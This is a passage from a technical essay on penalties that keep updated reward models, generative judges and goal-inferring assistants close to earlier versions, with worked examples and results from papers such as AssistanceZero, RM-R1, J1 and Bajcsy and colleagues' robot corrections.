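On the two-way tasks, where guessing would score 50%, EWC and the Laplace method retained surprisingly little of what the models had learned earlier. The methods all approximate the same kind of Bayesian update, so their performance depends heavily on the quality of the approximation. These results come from image classifiers, and the methods might rank differently on preference models.

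### The same trade-off in online learning

Researchers in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, reached the same formula without starting from beliefs. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, wrote that an update has to be "conservative", keeping what earlier trials taught, and "corrective", doing better if the same example came up again. Their new weights approximately minimise

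d(w_new, w_old) + η · L(w_new)

where d is a measure of distance and L is the loss on the latest example. Dividing by η turns this into the anchored update with λ = 1/η, so a small learning rate and a strong anchor are the same thing.

The choice of d determines the algorithm. Half the squared distance gives ordinary gradient descent. KL divergence, for weights that are positive and sum to one, gives the exponentiated gradient algorithm, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. If those weights are probabilities of rival hypotheses and L is the expected log loss, then this algorithm with η = 1 is Bayes' rule.

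Kivinen and Warmuth's updates are approximate because they replace the loss with its tangent at the old weights. *Implicit Online Learning* (Kulis and Bartlett, 2010) analyses the exact version. For squared error, the exact update is a gradient step with the learning rate η reduced to η / (1 + η‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Suppose a prediction is off by 1, with η = 1 and ‖x‖² = 4. The ordinary step changes the prediction by 4, leaving it off by 3 in the other direction, while the exact step leaves an error of 0.2. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to Bradley–Terry reward models, with a precision-weighted penalty in place of the past losses.

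### A penalty coefficient as a trust-region radius

A trust region can have the same effect as a penalty on change. Suppose a developer forbids the single weight from moving more than 0.5 from its old value of 2. The contrary choice pushes the weight down until it stops at the limit of 1.5. A penalty of (λ/2)(w − 2)² stops the weight where the slope of the loss, σ(w), equals the pull of the penalty, λ(2 − w). This happens at 1.5 when λ is σ(1.5)/0.5, or about 1.64.

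This λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable loss would fall if the developer relaxed the limit on the penalty term (w − 2)²/2. *Kullback Proximal Algorithms for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2012) shows that, for a simplified, concave model of the objective, the trust-region step is the penalised step whose coefficient makes the constraint hold with equality. If the unpenalised optimum already lies inside the region, the multiplier is zero.

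The matching λ depends on the batch, as in the toy case of the first section. It doubles to 3.27 when the batch has two contrary choices instead of one.

### Coefficients other than one

With a coefficient λ on the KL term, the best q is proportional to p(θ) · P(D | θ)^(1/λ), so each comparison counts as 1/λ of a comparison. Strzalecki shows an equivalent result with the coefficient on the data instead. In the example with short and long answers, λ = 2 lowers the probability of "short" from 0.8 to 0.67, while λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.2, as if the person had made the same choice twice. A trust region of radius 0.5 is equivalent to giving one contrary choice a weight of 0.61. If there are two contrary choices, each gets a weight of 0.31, so the second has no further effect.

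The Bayesian coefficient on the penalty is 1 when the loss is summed over comparisons. Developers usually average the loss over a batch instead, which makes the coefficient 1/500, or 0.002, for a batch of 500 comparisons. Leaving it at 1 would give the whole batch the influence of a single comparison.

There can be good reasons to depart from the Bayesian value of λ. Strzalecki points out that a behavioural economist would call underweighting the evidence an error, but some statisticians like it as a guard against a wrong model. For instance, 50 pairs labelled by one tired rater probably contain less information than 50 independent choices. But with a different λ, the result is generally no longer a posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a loss-based update is Bayesian only if the weighted loss is the negative log of a genuine probability,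 apart from a term that doesn't depend on θ. With λ = 2, the update uses the square roots of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities. These add up to 1.41 when the scores are equal and to 1.28 when they differ by 2, so no fixed rescaling makes them probabilities. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that developers then have to calibrate the coefficient, because probability theory no longer determines it.

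### Errors that build up

Updating batch by batch gives the same result as a single update on all the data only if every step is exact. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors from repeated approximation may accumulate until the model forgets old tasks. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) also notes that its recursive method finds different weights and curvature than fitting all the data at once would.

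The one-weight model shows the effect on a small scale. After ten contrary choices, a joint fit moves the weight from 2 to −0.90 and its precision from 1 to 3.06. Ten separate Laplace updates give a weight of −0.92 and a precision of 3.24, so the estimate is slightly off and too confident. Because of the excess confidence, the next update penalizes change too strongly. The error is small here, but a model with one weight has no interactions between weights to lose.

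### Counting old data twice

The old belief already reflects the old data, so a developer who anchors to it and also replays old comparisons counts them twice. In the earlier example, two choices of the longer answer should leave "short" with a probability of 0.2. If the developer replays the first choice while processing the second, the probability drops to 0.06 instead.

VCL's optional store of old examples avoids this. Nguyen and colleagues leave the stored examples out of the belief they carry forward and add them only to a temporary copy used for predictions. Huszár solves it by keeping a separate penalty for each dataset and dropping that dataset's penalty before training on it again.

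Using several anchors can count the same data twice, even without replay. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe keeping the weights close to both the weights learned after the first task and those learned after the second. Huszár objects that the second set of weights already reflects the first task, because the first anchor helped to produce it. Suppose batches A, B and C, each taken alone, would put a weight at 2, 0 and 0, each with precision 10. After A and B the weight is 1 with precision 20, and after C it should be 0.67. Separate anchors at 2 and 1, each with precision 10, put it at 1.0, which is too close to A's estimate of 2. Huszár recommends a single anchor at the latest weights, with the precisions from all earlier tasks added together.

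This bias may not matter much in practice. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the diagonal Laplace method, which uses the single anchor, scored below EWC on all three sequences. Huszár also notes that tuning the coefficients can partly offset the bias.

### A world that changes

All of this assumes that a single θ produced every batch. If people's preferences change, the exact posterior counts outdated choices as much as recent ones, and its precision keeps growing. When nine batches each estimate a weight as 2 with precision 10, a tenth that estimates it as −2 with the same precision moves the combined estimate only to 1.6, and it takes nine such batches to bring it to zero. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* makes this criticism of EWC, VCL and online Laplace methods, arguing that they prevent forgetting but cannot discard outdated information.

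## Which quantity should stay close to the old model?

The Bayesian penalty keeps a belief about the weights close to an earlier belief. But policy training uses only the scores that the weights produce, so a developer could instead keep the reward model's predictions close to the old model's and let the weights change. A developer could also keep the features inside the network close to their earlier values or, for a judge that explains its verdicts, keep the text of the explanation close to the old model's.

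### Weights

The simplest penalty is the plain squared distance

(λ/2) · Σ_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

Penalizing the squared distance from the old weights requires only a copy of those weights. But two weight changes of the same size can change the scores by very different amounts. Suppose one unit of a network computes b · max(0, a · x) for a positive input x, and both a and b are 1. Changing (a, b) to (2, 0.5) leaves the output unchanged, while changing them to (1.5, 2) triples it. The squared distance from the old weights is 1.25 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

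The plain penalty also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If a reward model measures length in words instead of hundreds of words, its weight on length is 100 times smaller, and the penalty for the same change in behaviour is 10,000 times smaller. Elastic weight consolidation avoids this problem by multiplying each squared change by the weight's precision, which is 10,000 times larger when length is measured in words and so cancels the difference.

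Precision weighting doesn't help with a and b, however, because the output is equally sensitive to both at the old values. They therefore have the same precision, and the two moves still get the same penalty. The full table of second derivatives would penalize the second move nine times as much as the first, but for a model with 8 billion weights, that table has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing one precision per weight is feasible. It takes about 16 GB in a two-byte format, on top of 16 GB for the old weights.

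The precision-weighted penalty can also underestimate changes to the judgements the old model was most confident about. In a Bradley–Terry model, a comparison's contribution to the precision is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. At a score difference of 5, p is 0.993 and p(1 − p) is 0.0066. If training reduces that difference to zero, the prediction falls to 0.5. The penalty for this change is 0.08, while the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is 0.65. The penalty is too small because it assumes that the curvature at the old weights holds everywhere, and the loss is almost flat near a confident prediction.

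### Predictions

Measuring the change in predictions directly avoids these problems. The developer chooses a set S of answer pairs and adds

λ · average over S of KL(p_old ‖ p_new), where p = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. When S consists of the new batch's own pairs, the method is called learning without forgetting. Apart from a constant, the KL term is the usual log loss with the old model's probability in place of the human label. The developer can run the old model over S once and store one number per pair. The developer also has to keep the pairs, though not their labels, and process some of them at every training step.

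The choice of pairs determines what the penalty protects. In the earlier two-feature example, the old weights on accuracy and agreeableness were (2, 0), and in the new batch the winning answers were less accurate by 0.5 and more agreeable by 1. Three choices of S give three different results:

- New pairs only, with λ = 1. The old model gave the winning answers a probability of 0.27, and the penalty averages this with the label of 1, so training stops at 0.63. The old pair that set accuracy against agreeableness still falls from 0.88 to 0.53. The model learns less of the new preference and loses most of the old one anyway.
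- Old pairs that set accuracy against agreeableness, with a large λ. The weights can now move only if their difference stays at 2. Training reaches (8.4, 6.4), where the new pair is at 0.90 and the old one still at 0.88. But nothing protects old pairs that differ only in accuracy, and their prediction rises from 0.88 to above 0.99.
- Both kinds of old pair, with a large λ. Both weights stay at (2, 0), and the new pair stays at 0.27.

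With only two weights, the model can't satisfy all three kinds of pair, so the developer has to decide which old judgements matter most. A larger network can fit more kinds of pair at once, but it also makes many more judgements that S might not include.

If the old answers are no longer available, the current policy can write new ones. These resemble the answers the reward model will have to score next, but the old model's predictions may be unreliable on them. For example, the reward model described earlier learned from short answers that longer ones are better. Anchoring it on answers of 350 to 600 words would preserve a preference that people don't have at that length.

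### Why not match the raw scores?

It may seem simpler to penalise the squared change in each answer's score. But predictions depend only on score differences, so a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. A penalty on raw scores resists these harmless shifts, sometimes more strongly than it resists real forgetting:

| Scores for answers A and B | P(A over B) | Squared change in scores | KL(old ‖ new) |
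|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: 2.0 and 0.5 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Both scores rise by 1: 3.0 and 1.5 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Preference erased: 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

Subtracting each prompt's average score before comparing the models fixes this. The first change then costs nothing, and the second still costs 1.1.

The shift usually doesn't matter to the policy either. Lambert shows that the best policy under a KL-penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled to sum to one for each prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.

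Some systems do use the absolute level of the scores. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models together: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's average score, after passing through the logistic function, is low. If the Judge's raw scores on a task rise from 0 to 2, the Challenger's reward for difficulty drops from 0.5 to 0.12, even though the Judge ranks the answers as before. This is a reason to anchor the level of the scores in such systems, as well as the differences between them.

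Chu and colleagues don't anchor either. In each round they continue training from the Judge's previous weights and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs made from the latest outputs. The system still improved through at least ten rounds, while rival methods declined after two. So retraining without an anchor isn't always harmful, at least when each pair's label is determined by how the pair was made. In one kind of pair, for example, the preferred answer is one the Challenger assembled from the Solver's answers to easier subtasks, and the rejected answer is the Solver's one-shot answer.

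### Features inside the network

A typical reward model consists of a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called hidden states or features, and a small reward head that turns the features into a score. The head starts with random values, and training it can distort the pretrained features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, limit the distortion by keeping the language model's original output layer next to the reward head and training both:

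L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

In their default version, L_text is −log σ(β log π(y_c | x)), which falls as the language model gives more probability to y_c, the answer people preferred. Both output layers use the same features, so the features have to remain useful for writing text. To motivate the term theoretically, Yang and colleagues start from a reward model trained against an adversarial policy that searches for high-scoring answers, and show that under certain assumptions the problem reduces to the reward loss plus text losses of this kind.

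They tested the method on held-out pairs from the training collection and on two benchmarks from outside it. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives percentage accuracy for a model with 2 billion weights.

| Training comparisons | Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
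| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Freezing the features is the strictest constraint, and it gave the worst results in every column. The text loss, a softer constraint, helped most on unfamiliar data and when comparisons were scarce. It also reduced overoptimisation. When reward models with 7 billion weights picked the best of up to 405 answers, the chosen answers reached a gold score of about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. The method stayed robust when Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, although random flips may not resemble real human errors.

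These experiments cover a single round of training and use the pretrained language model as the reference, not an earlier reward model. The default version doesn't compute a distance from that language model. One variant does, using a loss taken from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With 40,000 comparisons, this variant scored 71.6 on HHH-Alignment, against 78.7 for the default.

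A reward model can forget an earlier batch even if its features stay the same. In the two-feature example, the features (accuracy and agreeableness) never changed, but the model forgot because the weights on them changed. A developer could keep the features close to those of an earlier reward model by penalising the squared distance ‖h_new − h_old‖² on chosen answers, but would also have to limit changes to the reward head.

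### The text of a judge that reasons

Generative judges write an assessment before they give a score or pick a winner. Since they produce text, developers can train them by reinforcement learning, as if they were policies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, maximise

E[R] − β · KL(judge ‖ reference judge)

where R is 1 if the judge picks the answer that people preferred and −1 if it doesn't. The reference is the same judge just before reinforcement learning. For a generative judge, then, the KL penalty on the policy and the anchor on the reward model are one and the same term.

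DeepSeek's judge, DeepSeek-GRM, depends heavily on this term. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, gave the judge no separate reward for writing in the right format and instead used a larger KL penalty to preserve the format and avoid severe biases. Of the coefficients they tried (0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08), the largest was the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards other domains. This resembles forgetting, since training on a mixture of data made the judge less accurate on particular kinds of comparison. A coefficient above 0.08 might have worked better still.

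Other teams chose different settings. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0 for a judge with 8 billion weights and chose 0.01 based on accuracy on development data. Compared with no penalty, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style, from 69.8% to 73.4%. Five other measures rose or fell by less than one point. They set the coefficient to 0 for their 70-billion-weight judge to encourage exploration, even though more exploration had generally made the smaller judge slightly worse.

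In 2026 there was still no standard value for the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because it didn't improve their judges. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a value of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation but calls its results exploratory.

| Judge | KL coefficient | Reason given |
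|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion weights | 0.08 | Most stable of four values |
| J1, 8 billion | 0.01 | Best development accuracy of four values |
| J1, 70 billion | 0 | More exploration |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges, up to 8 billion | 0 | No gain from a penalty |
| ReviewGuard | 0.1 | Prevents overoptimisation |

Differences in other safeguards probably explain part of the disagreement. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning, after which 5–10% of outputs were still malformed. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for an invalid score and at least 0 for any valid one, which cut malformed outputs to below 1%. The best judges appeared after only 100 to 200 steps. DeepSeek-GRM trained for 900 steps and gave the same −1 to malformed outputs and wrong verdicts, so it depended more on the KL penalty.

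The evidence on format rewards is mixed. Both *RM-R1* and *J1* found that format rewards made little difference, which *RM-R1* attributes to earlier training that had already taught the format. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), removing the format reward raised the measure of bias from 10.8% to 13.6% and lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 49.7% to 42.9%, but accuracy rose slightly on two others. A badly chosen reward can also make training collapse, as happened when *IRPM* (2026) rewarded a judge for the strength of its preferences and the judge kept widening the gap between scores after it had the order right. The Bradley–Terry loss also keeps rewarding wider gaps on unanimous batches.

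The text penalty can penalize a change in wording more than a change in preference, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, or word fragment. Suppose a new judge phrases its reasoning slightly differently, adding 0.01 at each of 500 tokens, for a total of 5. If its probability for the old verdict also falls from 0.9 to 0.5, that adds only 0.51, so the new wording is penalized about ten times as much as the changed verdict. A developer who cares mainly about verdicts could add a separate penalty on the verdict's probability. The text penalty also takes a lot of compute, because the reference judge has to process every text that the new judge writes.

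The KL penalties in *RM-R1* and *ReviewGuard* keep the judge close to the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. None of the papers tests whether a judge keeps the preferences it learned from an earlier batch. A penalty meant to preserve those preferences would naturally use the previous round's finished judge as its reference.

### The direction of the KL

With more than two options, the two directions of KL divergence penalise clearly different mistakes. Suppose an old judge gives an answer a score of 4 with probability 0.49, a 7 with probability 0.49 and a 9 with probability 0.02. One new judge almost stops giving 7s, and another starts giving 9s half the time.

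| Probabilities of 4, 7 and 9 | KL(new ‖ old) | KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 (drops the 7) | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 (adopts the 9) | 1.27 | 0.60 |

KL(new ‖ old) mainly penalises the new model for giving high probability to outcomes that were unlikely under the old one, while KL(old ‖ new) mainly penalises it for giving very low probability to outcomes that were plausible under the old one.

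DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and ReviewGuard use KL(new ‖ old), as do *Think Twice* (2025), which cites training stability, and *FairJudge* (2026). This direction is convenient because reinforcement learning already samples text from the new judge, and, as Lambert explains, the penalty can be estimated by averaging log P_new − log P_old over those samples. But the penalty is small when the new judge drops something the old judge did only occasionally. If 10% of the old judge's assessments covered safety and none of the new judge's do, but the judge is otherwise unchanged, KL(new ‖ old) is only −log 0.9, or about 0.11, whereas KL(old ‖ new) is infinite.

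Distillation normally uses KL(old ‖ new), with the old model's outputs as targets. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) trains a judge on stored target distributions using the same KL direction, but to teach it a compressed form of reasoning rather than to preserve an earlier reward model.

For a preference between two answers, both directions of the KL divergence are easy to compute exactly, so the developer can choose based on which mistake would be worse. KL(new ‖ old) better preserves near-certain judgements, such as rejecting an answer that reveals someone's home address, while KL(old ‖ new) better preserves an even split on a matter of taste.

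The KL direction of the anchor is separate from the KL direction used to fit new data. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target). In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning forgot more than reinforcement learning, even though its loss favours covering everything in the target. Lambert explains this by noting that a pretrained model's behaviour has several clusters. Supervised training stretches the distribution towards the new data and draws probability away from old clusters, while reinforcement learning can move one cluster and leave the others alone. This explanation could apply to the text a judge model writes, but not to a single preference probability, which has no clusters.

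### The four options compared

| What stays close | Penalty | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)², with every F_i = 1 in the plain version | A copy of the old weights, plus one precision per weight | Equal penalties for changes with very different effects; weak protection for confident judgements |
| Predictions | KL(p_old ‖ p_new) on chosen pairs | Stored pairs and old predictions; extra training time | No protection for judgements that the pairs don't cover |
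| Features | A text loss, or ‖h_new − h_old‖² | An extra output layer, or stored features | The reward head can still forget |
| A judge's text | KL(new ‖ old) on sampled text | Running the old judge on every sample | Wording counts for more than the verdict |

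## How does a penalty on change work in a model that infers a person's goal?

AssistanceZero, a Minecraft assistant developed by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses a KL penalty to keep its predictions of a player's house close to its earlier predictions. Other goal-inference systems get a similar effect from a prior, and in small problems the prior can make a separate penalty unnecessary.

### A house the assistant can't see

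In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards, so the assistant has to infer this from the person's actions. In this version, they build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person knows the target house. They both gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

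Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns to act directly from reward. The best assistant trained this way built only 7.2% of the house. They think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the player's moves and because a sensible guess could still be wrong. Early in training most placements were mistakes, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing.

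AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. Its network takes the game's history as input and has four output layers, or heads. One proposes actions, one estimates future reward, one predicts the player's next action and one predicts the house. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate possible moves and pick a good one.

The goal-prediction head outputs a probability for each block type at each location, 11,000 numbers in all. This greatly simplifies a distribution over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. It can't represent, for example, that two walls are either both brick or both wood. But the reward adds up block by block, so the separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of a move. Suppose a location is empty, and the head gives a probability of 0.7 that the house has planks there and 0.3 that it should stay empty. Placing planks has an expected reward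 of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If later training on other houses lowers the 0.7 to 0.4, the expected reward becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant has no immediate reason to place the block.

### One round of training

The goal-prediction head is the part of the network that overfitted to recent houses. Laidlaw and colleagues train it with two loss terms:

λ_goal · [−log p_now(θ | h)] + λ_prev · KL(p_now(· | h) ‖ p_then(· | h))

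Here h is the history of a game up to some moment, and θ is the true house, which the training program knows because it set up the game. The first term is the usual log loss. The second uses KL(new ‖ old), where p_then is the prediction the network made when the game first reached h.

A training round has four steps:

1. Play: the assistant plays 256 games in parallel with a simulated player, for 64 timesteps each. The program then pauses the games, usually partway through.
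2. Store: the new timesteps go into a replay buffer, which holds 262,144 of them. The program also needs the network's original prediction for each one.
3. Train: the program draws 65,536 timesteps from the buffer and adjusts the network to lower the losses of all four heads.
4. Resume: the games continue with the new weights.

These settings suggest why the head overfits, though the paper doesn't state a reason. Each round adds 16,384 timesteps, so the buffer covers only the last 16 rounds. A game can last 1,500 timesteps, or more than 23 rounds. If games run to full length, the buffer holds only a few hundred houses, and the same house can be the correct answer for up to 1,024 timesteps. The network can lower its loss by memorising those houses, even if its predictions for other houses get worse.

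The buffer discards the stored predictions along with their timesteps, so the anchor is never more than about 16 rounds old. The penalty therefore limits how fast the predictions change, but not how far they can drift over all 500 rounds. It can't directly protect something that the network learned in round 10 and had already lost by round 300.

The penalty also doesn't stop the assistant from revising its prediction of the player's goal during a game. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant builds the walls too high, the player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removes the others. The histories before and after the correction are different, and each has its own stored prediction. The penalty compares predictions made for the same history at different stages of training, so it doesn't hold the prediction after the correction close to the one before it.

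### A penalty that grows during training

The log loss has a weight of 3 throughout, while the weight on the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 30. To see the effect, take one location where the stored prediction was 0.6 for planks and 0.4 for empty, and the true house has planks. If the network could set this one prediction freely, the two terms together would be lowest at these values:

| Round | Weight on the penalty | Best new probability of planks |
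|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 30 | 0.64 |

Late in training, then, one house barely changes the prediction. That is good if the stored 0.6 was right, meaning that 60% of the houses that could produce this history have planks there. Moving to 1.00 would then be overfitting. If the stored prediction was wrong, the penalty slows the correction, although the network can still move a little further each time it plays and stores new predictions.

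Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain why they increase the penalty's weight during training. One plausible reason is that the first predictions come from an untrained network and aren't worth preserving, while later ones are. The increase may also replace a falling learning rate, since a heavier penalty makes updates smaller and the listed learning rate is a constant 0.001.

### What the ablation can bear

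To check whether the penalty helps, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second assistant without it. They tested both with a simulated player on houses not used in training.

| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the house built by the assistant | 25.2 ± 4.6% | 18.1 ± 5.1% |
| Blocks placed or broken by the player | 154 ± 9 | 167 ± 10 |
| Share of the house completed by both | 77.5 ± 3.2% | 76.8 ± 2.6% |

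Without the penalty, the assistant did less of the work and the player did more, but together they finished about as much of the house. The ranges overlap in every row, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to look at the uncertainty of the difference itself. If the two sets of test games were independent, the gap is 7.1 ± 6.9 points in the first row (√(4.6² + 5.1²) ≈ 6.9) and 13 ± 13 actions in the second.

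The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± means, which the paper doesn't define for this table. If the ± values are 90% confidence intervals, like those in the paper's study with human players, the interval for the first gap just about excludes zero. If they are standard errors, the first gap is hardly larger than its standard error, which would be weak evidence.

The ablation probably used few test games, perhaps around 100, because its intervals are about three times as wide as those in the paper's main results, which used 1,000. The example command for testing an assistant in the published code, PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, also uses 100 games. More test games would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how much the result varies between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

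The ablation also measured building performance, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how well the head predicted older houses with and without the penalty. The penalty might therefore have helped in some way other than reducing forgetting, such as making training steadier. They didn't compare the penalty with a larger replay buffer or a constant weight. A separate study with 16 human players had no condition without the penalty.

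The penalty probably helped this assistant somewhat, but the result is weak evidence about other systems. The penalty was not essential, since the assistant without it still built more than twice as much as the best PPO assistant. Removing the network's recurrent memory hurt performance far more, reducing the assistant's share of the house to −0.6%.

### Robots that learn from a push

A robot can also update its estimate of what a person wants during a task. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug to a table. If the arm holds the mug too high, the person pushes it down. Ordinary controllers give way and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot treats the push as evidence about its reward function, a weighted sum of features such as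 closeness to the table.

The robot first spreads the effect of the push along its planned path, to estimate the path that the person would prefer. It then adds up the features along both paths and updates its weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ_preferred − Φ_planned)

Φ is the feature totals and α is the step size. If the preferred path is closer to the table, the weight on closeness rises and the robot replans the rest of its movement.

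The update looks like a step from the last estimate, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from a Gaussian prior around the robot's initial estimate, θ_0. After some approximations, the most probable weights are those that maximise

Σ θ · (Φ_preferred − Φ_planned) − ‖θ − θ_0‖² / (2α)

where the sum runs over all the corrections so far. The second term is a squared-distance penalty of strength 1/α. The solution is θ_0 plus α times the sum of all the feature differences, which equals the last estimate plus α times the newest difference. For example, let α be 0.5 and let the weight on closeness start at 0. Two pushes with feature differences of 0.4 and 0.3 raise it to 0.2 and then to 0.35. Handling both pushes together gives 0.5 × 0.7, which is also 0.35. The robot can therefore anchor to its last estimate and discard the old corrections without changing the result.

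The approximate formula is convenient, but under it corrections never make the estimate more precise, because each one adds a term that is linear in θ and so has no curvature. The hundredth correction can move the weights as far as the first. In the Bradley–Terry example with one weight, by contrast, each comparison made the old estimate slightly harder to move.

Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to keep a cup upright, hold it near the table or keep it away from a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used less force and spent less time correcting it than with an ordinary controller. On a 7-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the ordinary controller, though they didn't find it significantly more predictable. The ordinary controller never updated its weights, so the experiment supports learning from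 pushes but doesn't test the strength of the penalty on change.

A later paper, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), compares this single estimate with a full Bayesian belief. It simulated a robot that kept a probability for each of two possible weights, 0 and 1. With the full belief, normalised regret, a measure of the reward lost through not knowing the right weight, was 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the single estimate. The single estimate did modestly worse, but the full belief was feasible only because the problem was tiny.

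Corrections can also teach a robot things that the person didn't mean. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The ordinary update changed both weights, and the person then had to undo the unintended change. A variant updates only the weight of the feature that changed most and holds the others fixed for that step. It cut the average number of timesteps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. A stronger squared penalty would have shrunk both the intended and the accidental change. When the simulated person made precise corrections, the variant and the ordinary update did equally well.

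### Exact inference, where the prior does the work

If there are only a few possible goals, a program can list them all and apply Bayes' rule directly. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated person and robot that cooperate to fetch one of four coloured gems from a maze. For each gem, a planner calculates how probable the latest actions would be if that gem were the goal, assuming the team usually takes efficient routes. The results had a correlation of 0.96 with the guesses of human observers.

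Suppose each of the four gems starts with a 0.25 probability of being the person's goal. The person's first step has a probability of 0.7 if the goal is the blue or green gem and 0.2 if it is the red or yellow one. The second step has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is the blue gem and 0.2 otherwise. The probability that the goal is the blue gem then rises from 0.25 to 0.39 after the first step and to 0.72 after the second.

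No extra penalty is needed here, because Bayes' rule already amounts to an anchored update with a KL coefficient of one. A second KL penalty of the same size would give each step half its weight and leave the probability of blue at 0.49 instead of 0.72. The model also doesn't forget the way neural networks can, because the planner computes the action probabilities for each gem separately and new evidence doesn't alter the planner.

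AssistanceZero's head approximates the same kind of calculation, because its log loss, averaged over all possible games, is lowest when each prediction equals the exact posterior probability. With unlimited varied games and a flexible enough network, it wouldn't need the penalty either. The penalty compensates for training on a few hundred houses at a time with shared weights.

Exact inference is only as accurate as its model of how people act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which keeps an exact belief over two target shapes in a block-building task, notes that each update depends on the person's whole policy, not just on the action observed. The usual assumption that people act nearly optimally can be badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tested models of human players on the actions of real people playing alone. Two models they had trained to maximise reward had log losses of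 12.2 and 6.9, compared with 1.9 for the best model trained to imitate people. A learned goal predictor has the same problem, because it trains on games with a simulated player.

An assistant can also misread its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has stood still so far. If it treats its own inaction as part of the person's plan, it may conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. The paper's assistant therefore updates only on what the person does and says. It still lists every possible goal, which is practical with four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks.

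It is impossible to list all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, and exact inference can become impractical even with few goals if the person's plans are hidden and the observations are noisy. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a method that instead carries forward weighted samples, each with one possible goal and plan. For goals expressed in ordinary language, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier method, GOOD, that adds and removes candidate goals during a conversation. GOOD estimates how well each goal fits by having a language model play a user with that goal.

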